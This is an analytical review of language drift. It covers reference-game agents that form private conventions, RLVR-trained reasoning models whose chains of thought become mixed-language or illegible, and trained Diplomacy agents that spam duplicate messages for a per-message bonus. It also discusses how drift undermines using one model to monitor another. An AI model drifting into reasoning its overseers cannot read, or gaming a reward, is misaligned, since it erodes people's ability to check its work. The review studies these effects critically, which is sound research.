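People's success fell while the partner's rose on the same kind of message. This suggests that training did more than make the speaker better at finding distinctive captions, since that should have helped people too. Under the simple assumption that people always choose correctly when a caption distinguishes the pictures and guess otherwise, the share of captions that failed to help them grew from 16% to 24%.

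If each condition had 400 independent judgments, the drop in human success from 92% to 88% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The paper's main results give 93% for what appears to be the same first condition. With that figure, the drop is 5 points and just exceeds its margin of error. The evidence that people did worse therefore depends on a one-point difference between two tables. The researchers also don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

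The joint listener's rise from 88% to 96% is much too large to be sampling error on 1,000 pairs, but it has more than one possible explanation. In the last condition, the listener's image network was learning too. That network was first trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, so further training on clip-art could have made it better at recognizing the images without any private convention. This explanation doesn't apply to the rise from 88% to 92%, where only the speaker's image network was newly allowed to change.

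Even the speaker with the largest gap was useful to people. Human listeners scored 88% with its captions, compared with 81% with captions picked at random and 87% with captions picked by a simple rule that avoids words in the distractor's captions. Training on reward had taught the speaker something about choosing informative captions, and any private signals it used took away only part of that benefit.

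### Was there a pact about Mike's hat?

The message "Mike has a hat" was true of both pictures, but the joint listener still chose the right one, which Lazaridou and colleagues attribute to a pact between the two networks. A listener that guesses is right half the time, so a single correct choice cannot establish a pact. The paper doesn't report how often the joint listener succeeds when the message fits both pictures equally well, which would be better evidence.

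A later experiment makes a rough count possible. Tsvilodub and Franke (2023), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Abilities of Image Captioners on A3DS*, followed the multi-task method with computer-drawn scenes of a single object in a room. Six labelled features describe each scene completely: the object's shape, colour, size and position, and the colours of the wall and floor. A program can therefore check whether a caption names a feature that only the target has. If a share $d$ of the captions does so, and the listener uses those captions perfectly and guesses on the rest, its expected success is

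$$d+\frac{1-d}{2}$$

The researchers don't make this comparison themselves, but their figures for the agents trained on random pairs of pictures allow it.

| Test pairs alike in at least | Captions naming a difference (%) | Expected success (%) | Joint listener's success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 82 | 91 | 92 |
| Two features | 58 | 79 | 89 |
| Three features | 53 | 76 | 86 |

When the pictures differed in many ways, the captions' literal content was enough to explain the listener's success. On more similar pairs, the listener did about 10 points better than that content could explain. Each test set contained 7,500 pairs, so the gap is not sampling error. The agents seem to have passed on information that the words do not state, as they would with a pact like the one about Mike's hat.

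The excess could also have less interesting causes. Some captions were garbled, such as "a tiny red ball green near the floor in green of", with the last word repeated nine times. When a colour occurred twice in the picture, the program counted it only if it appeared with the right noun, though the listener may have needed less to identify it. Captions also named 0.14 false features on average, which could have worked as signals. Omissions can be informative in ordinary English too, since a person who would normally mention a red wall may conclude that the wall isn't red if the caption doesn't mention it. Tsvilodub and Franke say that structural drift may have contributed to the patterns they found. No people played this game, so it is evidence of hidden signals, but doesn't show that a human listener would have missed all of them.

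### Skill differences between listeners

The gap between the joint listener and people depends on how good each is at the task, as well as on drift. This is clearest for the two speakers that send human captions and have nothing to learn.

| How the human caption was chosen | Joint listener (%) | Fixed listener (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 74 | 72 | 81 |
| By avoiding words in the distractor's captions | 73 | 82 | 87 |

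People did 14 points better than the joint listener with the second speaker, which could not have drifted. People are better than these small networks at reading captions and comparing pictures. A gap near zero therefore does not prove that a speaker kept to ordinary English, since a private code might have raised a weak listener to the human level. The noisy-channel reranker could have drifted somewhat even though its two scores, 83% and 86%, are close.

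For the speakers that clearly drifted, the difference in skill instead makes the gap an underestimate. The multi-task speaker's joint listener reached 94% despite being less skilled at the task, while people and the fixed listener both reached only 71%. According to the paper's appendix, the fixed listener's image network was allowed to adapt to the clip-art scenes during pretraining, while the joint listener's stayed unchanged. Better image recognition therefore can't explain the joint listener's 23-point lead over the fixed listener, so the lead must come from what it had learned about this speaker's messages. The researchers don't report the fixed listener's success in the two conditions with human captions in which image networks changed. A fall there, measured on 1,000 more test pairs, would have confirmed the fall among people.

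A gap between machine and human listeners can appear even without joint training. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) had an off-the-shelf image-search network use captions from an off-the-shelf captioner to pick out one video frame from ten nearly identical ones. They then gave people the same task.

| Captions written by | Search network correct (%) | People correct (%) |
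|---|---|---|
| Captioner | 50.0 | 12.8 |
| People | 16.3 | 54.3 |

Chance is 10%, so the captioner's sentences barely helped people. The network's 50% is partly an artefact, because the researchers chose equal numbers of cases in which it had succeeded and failed. On the full set, the network scored 27.9% with the captioner's sentences and 17.4% with human ones, a smaller difference in the same direction. The two systems had never trained together, so they could not have developed a private code that way. However, both used the image encoder CLIP, and details it picks up may have shaped the captioner's wording in ways that only another CLIP-based system could use.

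The agents in the clip-art game also started from the same image network, so a shared view of the pictures could have helped them. But it doesn't seem to have been enough to produce a gap between joint listeners and people, who scored within a point of each other when the captioner had no reward training.

Since 2020, the difference in skill between machines and people has often reversed. In one condition of *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-4o described one of ten invented flags in up to five words of plain English. A second copy of GPT-4o found the right flag 97% of the time, 15 people managed 85%, and the weaker model Pixtral only 40%. None of these listeners had trained with the speaker. For the same messages, the gap between machine and human success would be +12 points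 with GPT-4o as the listener and −45 with Pixtral. The 12 points may reflect GPT-4o's skill at the task or an advantage in reading a copy of itself, and the experiment cannot separate the two. In 2020 a positive gap was hard to explain by skill, because the networks were worse than people at the game, but with current models it needs a control for skill.

One control is to measure both the machine and human listeners before and after the speaker trains on reward, then compare the changes. If the machine listener improves and people don't, a constant difference in skill cannot explain the different changes.

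### When the fixed listener gives the reward

The fixed listener predicted people's success well, so Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four speakers using it as the source of reward. The table compares these retrained speakers with the same speakers after training with a joint listener.

| Speaker | Fixed listener: joint training (%) | Fixed listener: retrained (%) | People: joint training (%) | People: retrained (%) |
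|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-tuned, KL penalty | 77 | 81 | 69 | 75 |
| Multi-task, caption weight 0.1 | 71 | 80 | 71 | 68 |
| Direct reranker | 81 | 93 | 81 | 86 |
| Noisy-channel reranker | 84 | 88 | 86 | 87 |

With human listeners, two speakers improved by 5 or 6 points, and the other two hardly changed or got slightly worse. Each of these differences is close to the margin of error or inside it. The fixed listener's success rose for all four speakers, by about 7 points on average compared with 2 for people. The multi-task speaker gained 9 points with the fixed listener and lost 3 with people. When the fixed listener was used only to evaluate speakers, its score was a good stand-in for human judgment. Once the speakers trained to raise that score, it overstated how well they communicated.

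Wang and colleagues traced this kind of overfitting to the listener's overconfidence. Their frozen listener, trained on descriptions of coloured shapes, still assigned a probability near 1 to a single choice when given strings unlike any in its training data. When they averaged the choices of 30 separately trained listeners, which differ on nonsense strings, the share of the speaker's words related to shapes and colours rose from 1% to 48%. A speaker limited to 15 relevant words and symbols still did 10 points worse on new games with an unfamiliar listener than with its training partner, so restricting the vocabulary did not remove all dependence on a particular listener.

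*Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (2023) reports that captions from a model tuned against a fixed, off-the-shelf image-search network nevertheless helped people pick out the target better than human-written captions did.

Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, measured how often human and machine listeners succeeded before and after the speaker was trained. The speaker, a 7-billion-parameter version of the vision-language model Molmo, describes an object marked in a photograph. They trained it with several frozen listeners, using REINFORCE and a KL penalty, then tested it on people and on Qwen2.5-VL, which was not used in training. Before training, people found the object 75.2% of the time and Qwen 45.7%, partly because Qwen had to outline the object and people only had to click on it. The changes from these starting points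 are therefore more informative than the gap between them.

| What earned the reward | Words per message | Change for Qwen (points) | Change for people (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice after the whole message | 18.1 | +16.3 | +10.8 |
| Each word that brought the listener's guess closer | 4.4 | +6.5 | −1.3 |
| Words up to the first correct guess | 2.0 | +0.5 | −8.4 |

Rewarding the final choice helped both kinds of listener. The word-by-word reward helped only the machine, and Wright and Suhr suspect that the speaker had picked up habits that people find harder to understand. The two-word messages give stronger evidence of a mismatch, since people lost over 8 points while Qwen lost nothing. But a person may need more words than a network does, even if the remaining words have no private meaning. When Wright and Suhr removed the KL penalty in a test with another of their rewards,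 messages shrank to one or two tokens.

Short messages can work well for people if the convention behind them forms during the conversation. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) trains a speaker based on the model Gemma 3, which describes the same four pictures several times to the same listener. The training uses simulated games to make the speaker prefer the shortest description that a model listener had understood. In games with people and photographs, its messages became 41% shorter from the first round to the last, while people's success rose by about 15%. The human listeners learned the correct answer after every guess, so they could still follow when the speaker dropped "kites" from a description it had first given in full. The people who read about Mike's hat had no earlier rounds to learn from, because that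 speaker and its partner had settled on their convention during training.

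## Drift in the reasoning of large language models

Interest in language drift revived when developers began to train large language models much as researchers had trained speakers in the earlier games. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning, often thousands of words, before it answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), a program checks the answer against a known solution to determine the reward, which doesn't depend on how the reasoning is worded.

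### One reward for every word

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used this method on a pretrained language model without first showing it any examples of good reasoning. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It earned reward for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer between the required markers. For each question, the model wrote 16 attempts, and the training program compared the reward of each attempt, $r_i$, with the rewards of the whole group:

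$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If four attempts receive a reward of 1 and the other twelve receive 0, $A_i$ is about 1.73 for the correct attempts and −0.58 for the others. The update uses the same $A_i$ for every word of an attempt, so a garbled passage that precedes a correct answer becomes more probable along with the useful steps.

Guo and colleagues also included a small KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. But they replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, about 25 times in total, so the penalty slowed change without tying the model to its original language.

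The training raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. However, the reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

### English and Chinese in one argument

For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues added a reward for staying in one language:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words}}$$

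They tested the extra reward on a model with 7 billion parameters, much smaller than R1-Zero. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on, but the mixing stayed stable when the reward was added. Accuracy with the reward was about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in coding. The formula does not penalise most kinds of drift, since a nonsensical argument made of English words would earn the full reward.

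It is less clear that the answer reward caused the mixing. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, gave 500 mathematics problems in Chinese to models from different stages of training.

| Model | Last kind of training | Problems with a language switch (%) | Switches per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Predicting text | 14.8 | 1.98 |
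| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and preferences | 8.8 | 0.36 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4 | 7.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human examples and preferences | 8.4 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with language reward | 27.1 | 4.39 |

Results for the Qwen models support the idea that RLVR produces language mixing, but results for the DeepSeek models do not fit it well. R1-Zero was trained with rewards for answers and format alone, yet it switched languages less than R1, which was also rewarded for not switching. This contradicts DeepSeek's own description, and Li and colleagues suggest the reason may be that they generated text by always taking the most probable next word. They also followed another small model through RLVR training and found that mixing increased step by step. In that model, mixed-language attempts tended to do better than single-language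 attempts at the same question, so the updates favoured them.

When Li and colleagues blocked all English words in QwQ-32B-Preview's answers to Chinese problems, accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. On questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, the same restriction improved accuracy. The model's switches to English seem to help on some problems and hurt on others. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) finds that the density of switching had no significant effect on accuracy.

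A model can also mix languages without losing meaning. For example, QwQ-32B-Preview used the English word "undefined" with its usual meaning in a Chinese sentence about dividing by zero. Because bilingual people mix languages too, Sullivan and Koller leave open whether doing so counts as drift.

### Illegible passages

Unreadable passages would be stronger evidence of drift, and *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) reports them inside otherwise normal reasoning. According to Sullivan and Koller, removing them considerably lowered accuracy, which suggests that the models could use these passages even though people could not read them.

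A later check undermined part of this evidence. Jose had run DeepSeek-R1 three times on each of 100 graduate-level science questions, using the hosting company Targon, and had GPT-4o grade the reasoning. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, repeated the test with the same code but a different host, Novita.

| Host | Mean illegibility | Attempts graded 7 or higher (%) | Correct (%) | Incorrect (%) |
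|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon | 4.31 | 20.3 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Novita | 2.28 | 0 | 40.5 | 28.8 |

No attempt through Novita scored above 5 for illegibility, and the model gave better answers. Much of the gibberish probably came from a faulty installation of the model at Targon and had little to do with DeepSeek's training. Jose called the new results "pretty convincing" and accepted that some of his paper's claims lacked good evidence. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and describes limitations of using a language model as the judge.

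Jose still thinks that models get some use out of illegible text. The removal test gives this view only limited support, because a drop in accuracy without the passage shows that the passage was better than nothing, but not that it was better than a readable one. In the Targon data, 42 of the 60 most illegible attempts ended in a wrong answer. Jose also generated 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and found very little overall relation between legibility and correctness, although legible reasoning did better on some questions and worse on others.

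Further examples come from models that only their developers can inspect. A comment on *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and attributes it to drift, arguing that nothing encouraged the model to write like a person. Sullivan and Koller quote the line "Ear illusions." from GPT-5's reasoning.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?* quotes a passage from the card that reports illegible reasoning from a few training tasks on which the model worked for a long time. In the sample, which seems to come from a card puzzle, hyphens join nearly all the words and rows of skulls interrupt the argument. But "2♣→cell" can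 still be read as moving the two of clubs to a free cell, so at least some symbols had kept their meaning after the grammar was gone. The model typically returned to more normal language shortly before using a tool or replying to a person.

Outsiders cannot repeat these observations the way nostalgebraist repeated Jose's, because the companies usually release only summaries of the reasoning.

### Three theorems about rewarding answers

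Sullivan and Koller's paper of October 2026 asks what RLVR allows in principle. Their measure of drift, $\mathrm{LD}(\pi)$, is the expected KL divergence between what people would write and what the model $\pi$ writes, counting both the reasoning $z$ and the answer $y$ to a question $x$. The expected reward is the probability of the correct answer, added up over all the reasoning that could lead to it:

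$$\mathcal{R}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{z}\pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z)\Big]$$

Because of the sum over $z$, two models that reach the right answer equally often earn the same reward, whatever they write on the way. The first theorem considers every sequence of models $\pi_0,\dots,\pi_n$ in which the reward never falls, and states that the drift of the last model has no upper limit:

$$\sup\,\mathrm{LD}(\pi_n)=\infty$$

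The proof constructs such a sequence. For each question, it takes the reasoning that people would be least likely to write and follows it with the most probable correct answer. As $n$ grows, the model produces this combination more often and keeps its original behaviour in only $1/(n+1)$ of cases. The reward never falls, while ordinary reasoning becomes less and less probable. If the model started out writing exactly as people do, the drift is about $\log(n+1)$, which is 2.3 when a tenth of the original behaviour remains, 4.6 when a hundredth remains, and has no upper limit.

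This extends the relabelling argument from the toy codes to whole texts. Like that argument, it shows only that the reward permits drift. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that RLVR does not cause drift merely by permitting it.

The second theorem concerns supervised training on examples that include the reasoning. If the model's average error on the distribution $D$ behind the examples never rises, there is a finite number $\gamma$ such that

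$$\sup\,\mathrm{LD}(\pi_n)\le\gamma$$

This is because $D$ is assumed to give every possible text at least a tiny probability. If a model almost ruled out some human text, its error on $D$ would therefore have risen greatly.

The limit may be too high to matter in practice. It grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability in human writing and its probability in $D$. If a text of 100 words is twice as probable per word in human writing, its ratio is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Real training also lowers the error on a finite set of examples. If a model memorises them and gets worse on the distribution they came from, the theorem no longer applies. Sullivan and Koller point out that a particular supervised run can drift further than a particular RLVR run.

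### Does readable reasoning cost reward?

The third theorem has the most far-reaching interpretation. For every cap $\epsilon$ on drift, there is a looser cap $\delta>\epsilon$ that allows a higher reward:

$$\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\delta}\mathcal{R}(\pi)\;>\;\max_{\mathrm{LD}(\pi)\le\epsilon}\mathcal{R}(\pi)$$

Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers cannot both prevent drift and get the highest possible reward, and they suggest that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning from more capable models.

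The proof holds even if the reasoning is readable. The best possible model gives all its probability to one answer per question, while people give every answer at least a tiny probability, so the divergence of the best model from people is infinite. Mixing a little of the best possible model into any model whose divergence is capped raises the reward, so doing this to the best capped model must push its divergence over the cap.

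Suppose that people reason correctly about a simple sum but write down a wrong answer one time in ten, and that a model reproduces the distribution of human reasoning exactly but writes down wrong answers less often. All of the model's drift then comes from its answers. The drift is 0.14 if the model makes one mistake in a hundred answers, 1.06 if it makes one in a million, and infinite if it never makes one.

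The result also changes if the cap applies only to the reasoning. In Sullivan and Koller's setting, a model may combine any reasoning with any answer, so a model that writes exactly like people and then always gives the right answer earns the highest possible reward without any drift in its reasoning.

They partly concede this point, writing that the divergence can come entirely from the answers. They still argue that a correct answer after faulty reasoning shows a change of meaning. This may be true of problems that people get wrong because they reason badly, but the argument doesn't cover careless slips, where the human reasoning already implied the correct answer.

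A real model can't attach a correct answer to arbitrary reasoning, since it often needs the reasoning to work the answer out. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether hard problems require strange text, and the theorem can't be used to calculate how much reward would be lost under a given cap. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's language reward as support, but the measured drop in performance was slight and limited to coding. They report no experiment of their own on the third theorem.

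### Guessing the answer from part of the reasoning

Their experiment compares RLVR with supervised training. They used three small models that had only been trained to predict text: Llama and Gemma, with about 1 billion parameters each, and Qwen, with 1.5 billion. The task was GSM8K, a set of school word problems with human-written solutions. They trained each model with RLVR and, separately, on the human solutions, using five random seeds for each method, for a total of 30 runs.

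For the legibility test, the researchers cut each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the beginning to nine tenths of its length, and had three small instruction-following models guess the answer from each part. They withheld the question so that these models could not solve the problem without the reasoning. A guess counted as right if it matched the trained model's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

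| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after RLVR (%) | 23 | 12 | 79 |
| Accuracy after supervised training (%) | 32 | 24 | 63 |
| Legibility of RLVR reasoning relative to supervised | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility to other runs of the same kind, relative to supervised | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| The same, at similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

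Each legibility figure is the area between two curves of successful guesses, so −0.24 does not mean 24 percentage points. A negative figure means that readers followed the RLVR reasoning less well, which was the case for Llama and Gemma but not for Qwen.

A weak model disagrees more often with a reader who continues its reasoning correctly, because it gives more wrong answers. Sullivan and Koller therefore repeated the comparison with versions of each model that had reached similar accuracy under both kinds of training. The gaps remained, so overall accuracy does not explain them.

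They also checked that the models used their reasoning, by replacing it with reasoning of similar length about another question. The probability of the original answer fell in every group of runs, but by only 0.05 for one supervised Gemma run in the similar-accuracy comparison. That makes Gemma's −0.18 less secure than Llama's −0.28.

The figures are limited evidence of drift because Sullivan and Koller compared the two kinds of training with each other and did not test how legible the models' reasoning was before training. RLVR may have made the reasoning harder to follow, or training on tidy human solutions may have made the other models' reasoning easier to follow. The readers' own training may also have included GSM8K solutions, which would have made that style more familiar to them.

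The sample texts show rather mild changes. In one problem, a groomer charges $100 to groom a dog and gives a 30% discount. The RLVR-trained Llama model calls the $100 "the total cost of the dog", subtracts the discount, and concludes that the grooming costs $70. Sullivan and Koller regard this as a shift in what the words refer to, but it could also be a single error by a weak model. The relay speaker used "punk" for "child" repeatedly, whereas there is no count of how often the Llama model used its phrase this way.

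### New tasks, separate directions

Sullivan and Koller argue that Qwen avoided drift because it could already solve the problems. Before training, its first answer was right 41% of the time, but it then invented further questions and answered those. The program scored the last answer, which lowered Qwen's accuracy. Sullivan and Koller estimate that around two thirds of Qwen's gain under RLVR came from learning to stop after the first answer.

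Llama and Gemma produced few correct solutions for training to reinforce. They had to find new ways of reasoning, and Sullivan and Koller think new ways of writing arose as a side effect. Gemma's smaller drift fits this account if the task was almost too hard for it. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, about half of all groups of 64 attempts contain no success. Every attempt in such a group earns the same reward, so the group provides no training signal.

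The explanation is plausible, but three models are little evidence for it. Qwen also differs from the other two in size and training data, and it is much more accurate. Any of these differences could explain its result. A stronger test would train one model on several tasks, some familiar and some new.

The last part of the experiment tested how well runs of the same model could interpret one another's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, runs trained with RLVR did worse than supervised runs. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted differently, much as separate pairs of agents settle on different toy codes. If so, a second model with the same training could not be relied on to monitor the first.

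But this comparison changes the readers as well as the texts. RLVR-trained Llama and Gemma models were worse at arithmetic than their supervised counterparts, which may have made them worse readers. Qwen's RLVR runs were better at arithmetic than its supervised runs, and their advantage in the comparison shrank from 0.56 to 0.39 at similar accuracy. The gaps for Llama and Gemma did not disappear at similar accuracy, which supports the paper's interpretation. A more direct test would also have each run read its own unfinished reasoning. If a run understood that reasoning much better than its sister runs did, that would be evidence of a private convention, as it is in a reference game when a joint listener does better than other listeners.

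### Legible reasoning and capable models

The reader test can also compare finished models. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning by 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic problems. They gave partial reasoning to two weak models and measured how often the weak models reached the correct answer.

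More accurate models tended to be less helpful to weak readers, with a correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after accounting for length. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, but ranked eleventh out of 12 for helpfulness. The helpfulness ranking barely changed with the choice of weak reader, which supports Sullivan and Koller's use of small readers.

Low helpfulness does not necessarily indicate drift, however, because a strong model can skip steps it does not need to spell out and still write perfect English. The correlation also compares different models, rather than the same model before and after RLVR. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with RLVR, came third for helpfulness.

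Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, trained a model using three other models as readers. They cut the model's reasoning short, had the readers continue it, and rewarded the model whenever a reader reached the same answer. A combined method added supervised training on the correct answers, which did not directly change the reasoning. The table averages their results over four sets of problems. "Admits hint" is how often the model acknowledged a suggested answer in the question when that suggestion had changed its own answer.

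| Training | Qwen3 accuracy (%) | Qwen3 admits hint (%) | Phi-4 accuracy (%) | Phi-4 admits hint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 65.9 | 51.5 | 56.7 |
| Reward for correct answers | 54.0 | 63.6 | 54.6 | 55.3 |
| Reward for agreement with readers | 48.1 | 69.9 | 49.3 | 60.4 |
| Combined method | 53.0 | 68.4 | 53.0 | 59.2 |

Rewarding only correct answers made the models slightly less open about the hint. The combined method made them more open about it and their reasoning easier to read. It also made them more accurate than they were without training, though 1.0 and 1.6 points less accurate than when only answers were rewarded. Sullivan and Koller's third theorem would suggest a drop in accuracy, but one this small could also come from the difficulty of training on two goals.

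### A text without a separate listener

A reader test can detect all three kinds of drift, but only when they change the reader's guess. It can miss structural drift because a reader may follow "36 / 2 = 18" despite badly broken grammar. It can also miss semantic drift. In the grooming example, a reader who sees everything but the last sentence has already seen "$100 − $30 = $70" and will probably guess 70, whatever "the cost of the dog" means. The test comes closest to measuring pragmatic drift, since it compares the reader's conclusion with the trained model's. But the readers are other language models, so a good score does not show that a person would draw the same conclusion.

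Reasoning also differs from the messages in the earlier games, where the speaker knew something that the listener had to learn, such as which picture was the target. A reasoning model writes for itself, and it still has access to the question when it reads its own text. The same parameters produce and interpret the words, so every update can change both how the model writes and how it reads. This resembles a listener trained jointly with the speaker more than a fixed one, and no outside partner penalises a private convention.

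The reasoning text may carry no information. If a speaker sends empty messages in a reference game, the listener can only guess, but a language model can do part of the work internally and write words that contribute nothing to the answer. Strange wording in reasoning may therefore be a code, a useless habit or noise. Sullivan and Koller's replacement test can distinguish a code from the other two for a text as a whole, but it can't show which sentences affected the answer.

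Some statements in a model's reasoning are also harder to check than a caption. A ranker or a person can check a caption against the picture, and a sentence such as "the discount is $30" can be checked against the problem. But "let me try another approach" describes what the model is doing, and neither the question nor the answer shows whether that description is true.

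## Word use among language-model agents in operation

Language-model agents write reasoning for their own use and messages to one another in negotiations, debates and public forums. In most of the exchanges researchers have studied, the agents were not being trained on reward at the time. In those exchanges, a change in wording is not language drift in the sense used for the controlled games, where reward changes the speaker's parameters.

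Yan, Yu and colleagues tracked a model as it learned a negotiation game (*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Pandey, Yang and colleagues had untrained models talk in pairs (*CORE*, 2026). Lin, Chang and colleagues compared a social network of AI agents with human forums (*Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, 2026).

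| Study | Who wrote the text | Amount of text | Trained on reward at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | A model playing Diplomacy | 6,400 game records from two training runs | Yes |
| Pandey and colleagues | Pairs drawn from eight open models | 5,760 dialogues of ten turns | No, only prompted |
| Lin and colleagues | Agents on the network MoltBook | Eight weeks of posts | No |

### A negotiator trained on reward

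In Full-Press Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power, compete for territory and negotiate by message. Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3, a 235-billion-parameter model, by comparing the rewards of 16 attempts at a time, much as DeepSeek did. They used no KL penalty, so the reward did not penalise the model for departing from its original wording. The model earned 1 point for gaining a supply centre, a territory that counts towards winning. In some phases it also earned 0.02 points for each message, regardless of content, so 50 messages earned as much as one supply centre.

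To search the game records, the researchers ran them through another model, Gemma 3, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its internal activity into many features. Each feature tends to respond to one pattern in the text, such as royal titles. The researchers then looked for features that became more or less active over the 25 training steps, and had a language model describe them and group similar ones.

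In the run that improved, the player increasingly switched to foreign languages, produced garbled characters, posed as an emperor and sent duplicate messages. The bonus explains the duplicate messages, but the player also began writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing. Yan and colleagues think that a habit learned for reward had spread to a similar action.

The garbled characters are structural drift. The foreign languages are harder to classify. Yan and colleagues list Italian, French, Spanish and Russian, and three of these are the languages of powers on the board, so the model may have been role-playing. That would be a change of strategy, and anyone who knew the language could still read the messages. Yan and colleagues do not report how many messages were garbled or in another language, or test whether the other players understood them. Only one of their two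 runs improved, and Sullivan and Koller found signs that separate runs of the same model can drift in different directions.

### Can people use these findings?

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 descriptions of how the player had changed. They found 85% of the descriptions based on grouped features helpful. To test whether such descriptions help in practice, Yan and colleagues then showed a reader two short passages, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which came later.

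Language models serving as readers scored 34 points higher when told that the player switched languages more as training went on. But the researchers had chosen the late passage from places where the switching occurred and the early one at random, which made the task easy for a reader who knew what to look for. The gain therefore shows that readers can recognise the switching, but it doesn't measure how much more common the switching became.

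In a study with 32 volunteers, people chose correctly 48% of the time without a hint, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy fell to 20% with a hint about foreign languages and 29% with one about garbled text, but rose to 100% with a hint about dividing the map into "my area" and "your area". Yan and colleagues note that several of the passage pairs for the foreign-language hint contained no foreign language.

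The study collected too few answers to show that signs of drift mislead people. The volunteers gave 277 answers across 18 hints, an average of at most about 15 per hint, so a score of 20% could mean two right answers out of ten. The study does show that experts can find a description helpful even when it is of little use to someone reading a short excerpt.

The researchers also gave an untrained model descriptions and examples of ten behaviours that had increased in training, such as proposing alliances and issuing ultimatums. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. This suggests that much of what the trained player had learned to say was ordinary English that another model could use. However, the list also included moves such as attacking Germany, which weakens this evidence. The paper reports a p-value of 0.006, but ten games per condition and the published spread of scores give a value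 of about 0.06.

### Word counts in conversations without training

Pandey and colleagues used two regularities of word frequency that hold roughly in human texts. Zipf's law relates how often a word occurs, $f$, to its rank $r$ in a list ordered from the most common word down. Heaps' law relates the number of different words, $V$, to the length of the text, $n$:

$$f(r)\propto r^{-\alpha},\qquad V(n)=K\,n^{\beta}$$

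In ordinary text, $\alpha$ is close to 1, so the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one. A $\beta$ of 0.6 means that doubling the length of a text increases its vocabulary by about 52%. Both laws can be applied without a human reference text, which makes them useful for studying free conversation.

The eight models had between 7 and 8 billion parameters. They received a one-sentence prompt to solve a puzzle together, outwit an opponent in a negotiation, or chat. The researchers pooled the 30 dialogues for each pairing and prompt before fitting the laws.

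| Prompt | Zipf exponent | Heaps exponent | Different words per pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 2.03 | 0.604 | 1,059 |
| Competitive | 1.97 | 0.600 | 1,163 |
| Casual | 1.90 | 0.637 | 1,699 |

The table does not support the abstract's claim that vocabulary grew faster in cooperative conversations than in competitive ones. The Heaps exponents for the two are almost equal ($p=0.84$), casual conversations have the highest exponent, and cooperative conversations contain the fewest different words.

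The Zipf exponents are also puzzling because they are about twice as large as the formula would suggest. The paper lists the software package powerlaw among its tools, and that package normally fits a related exponent, which describes how many words occur once, twice and so on, and is close to 2 in ordinary text. If the table contains this exponent, a higher value means that the most common words dominate less, which is the opposite of the researchers' interpretation.

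Word-frequency statistics could not detect two agents swapping "kite" and "ball" throughout a conversation, even with the right exponent, because the list of frequencies would stay the same. A change of topic can also alter the frequencies without any word changing its meaning. These statistics are better at revealing repetition and a shrinking vocabulary, as they did in the translation relay.

CORE, the score the paper is named after, combines repetition, the similarity of successive turns and the variety of conversational patterns. It doesn't measure whether statements are true either. In one cooperative dialogue, two models describe puzzle pieces to each other and say they have found them, although the prompt gave them no puzzle. The dialogue scores 0.285, well above the cooperative average of 0.163.

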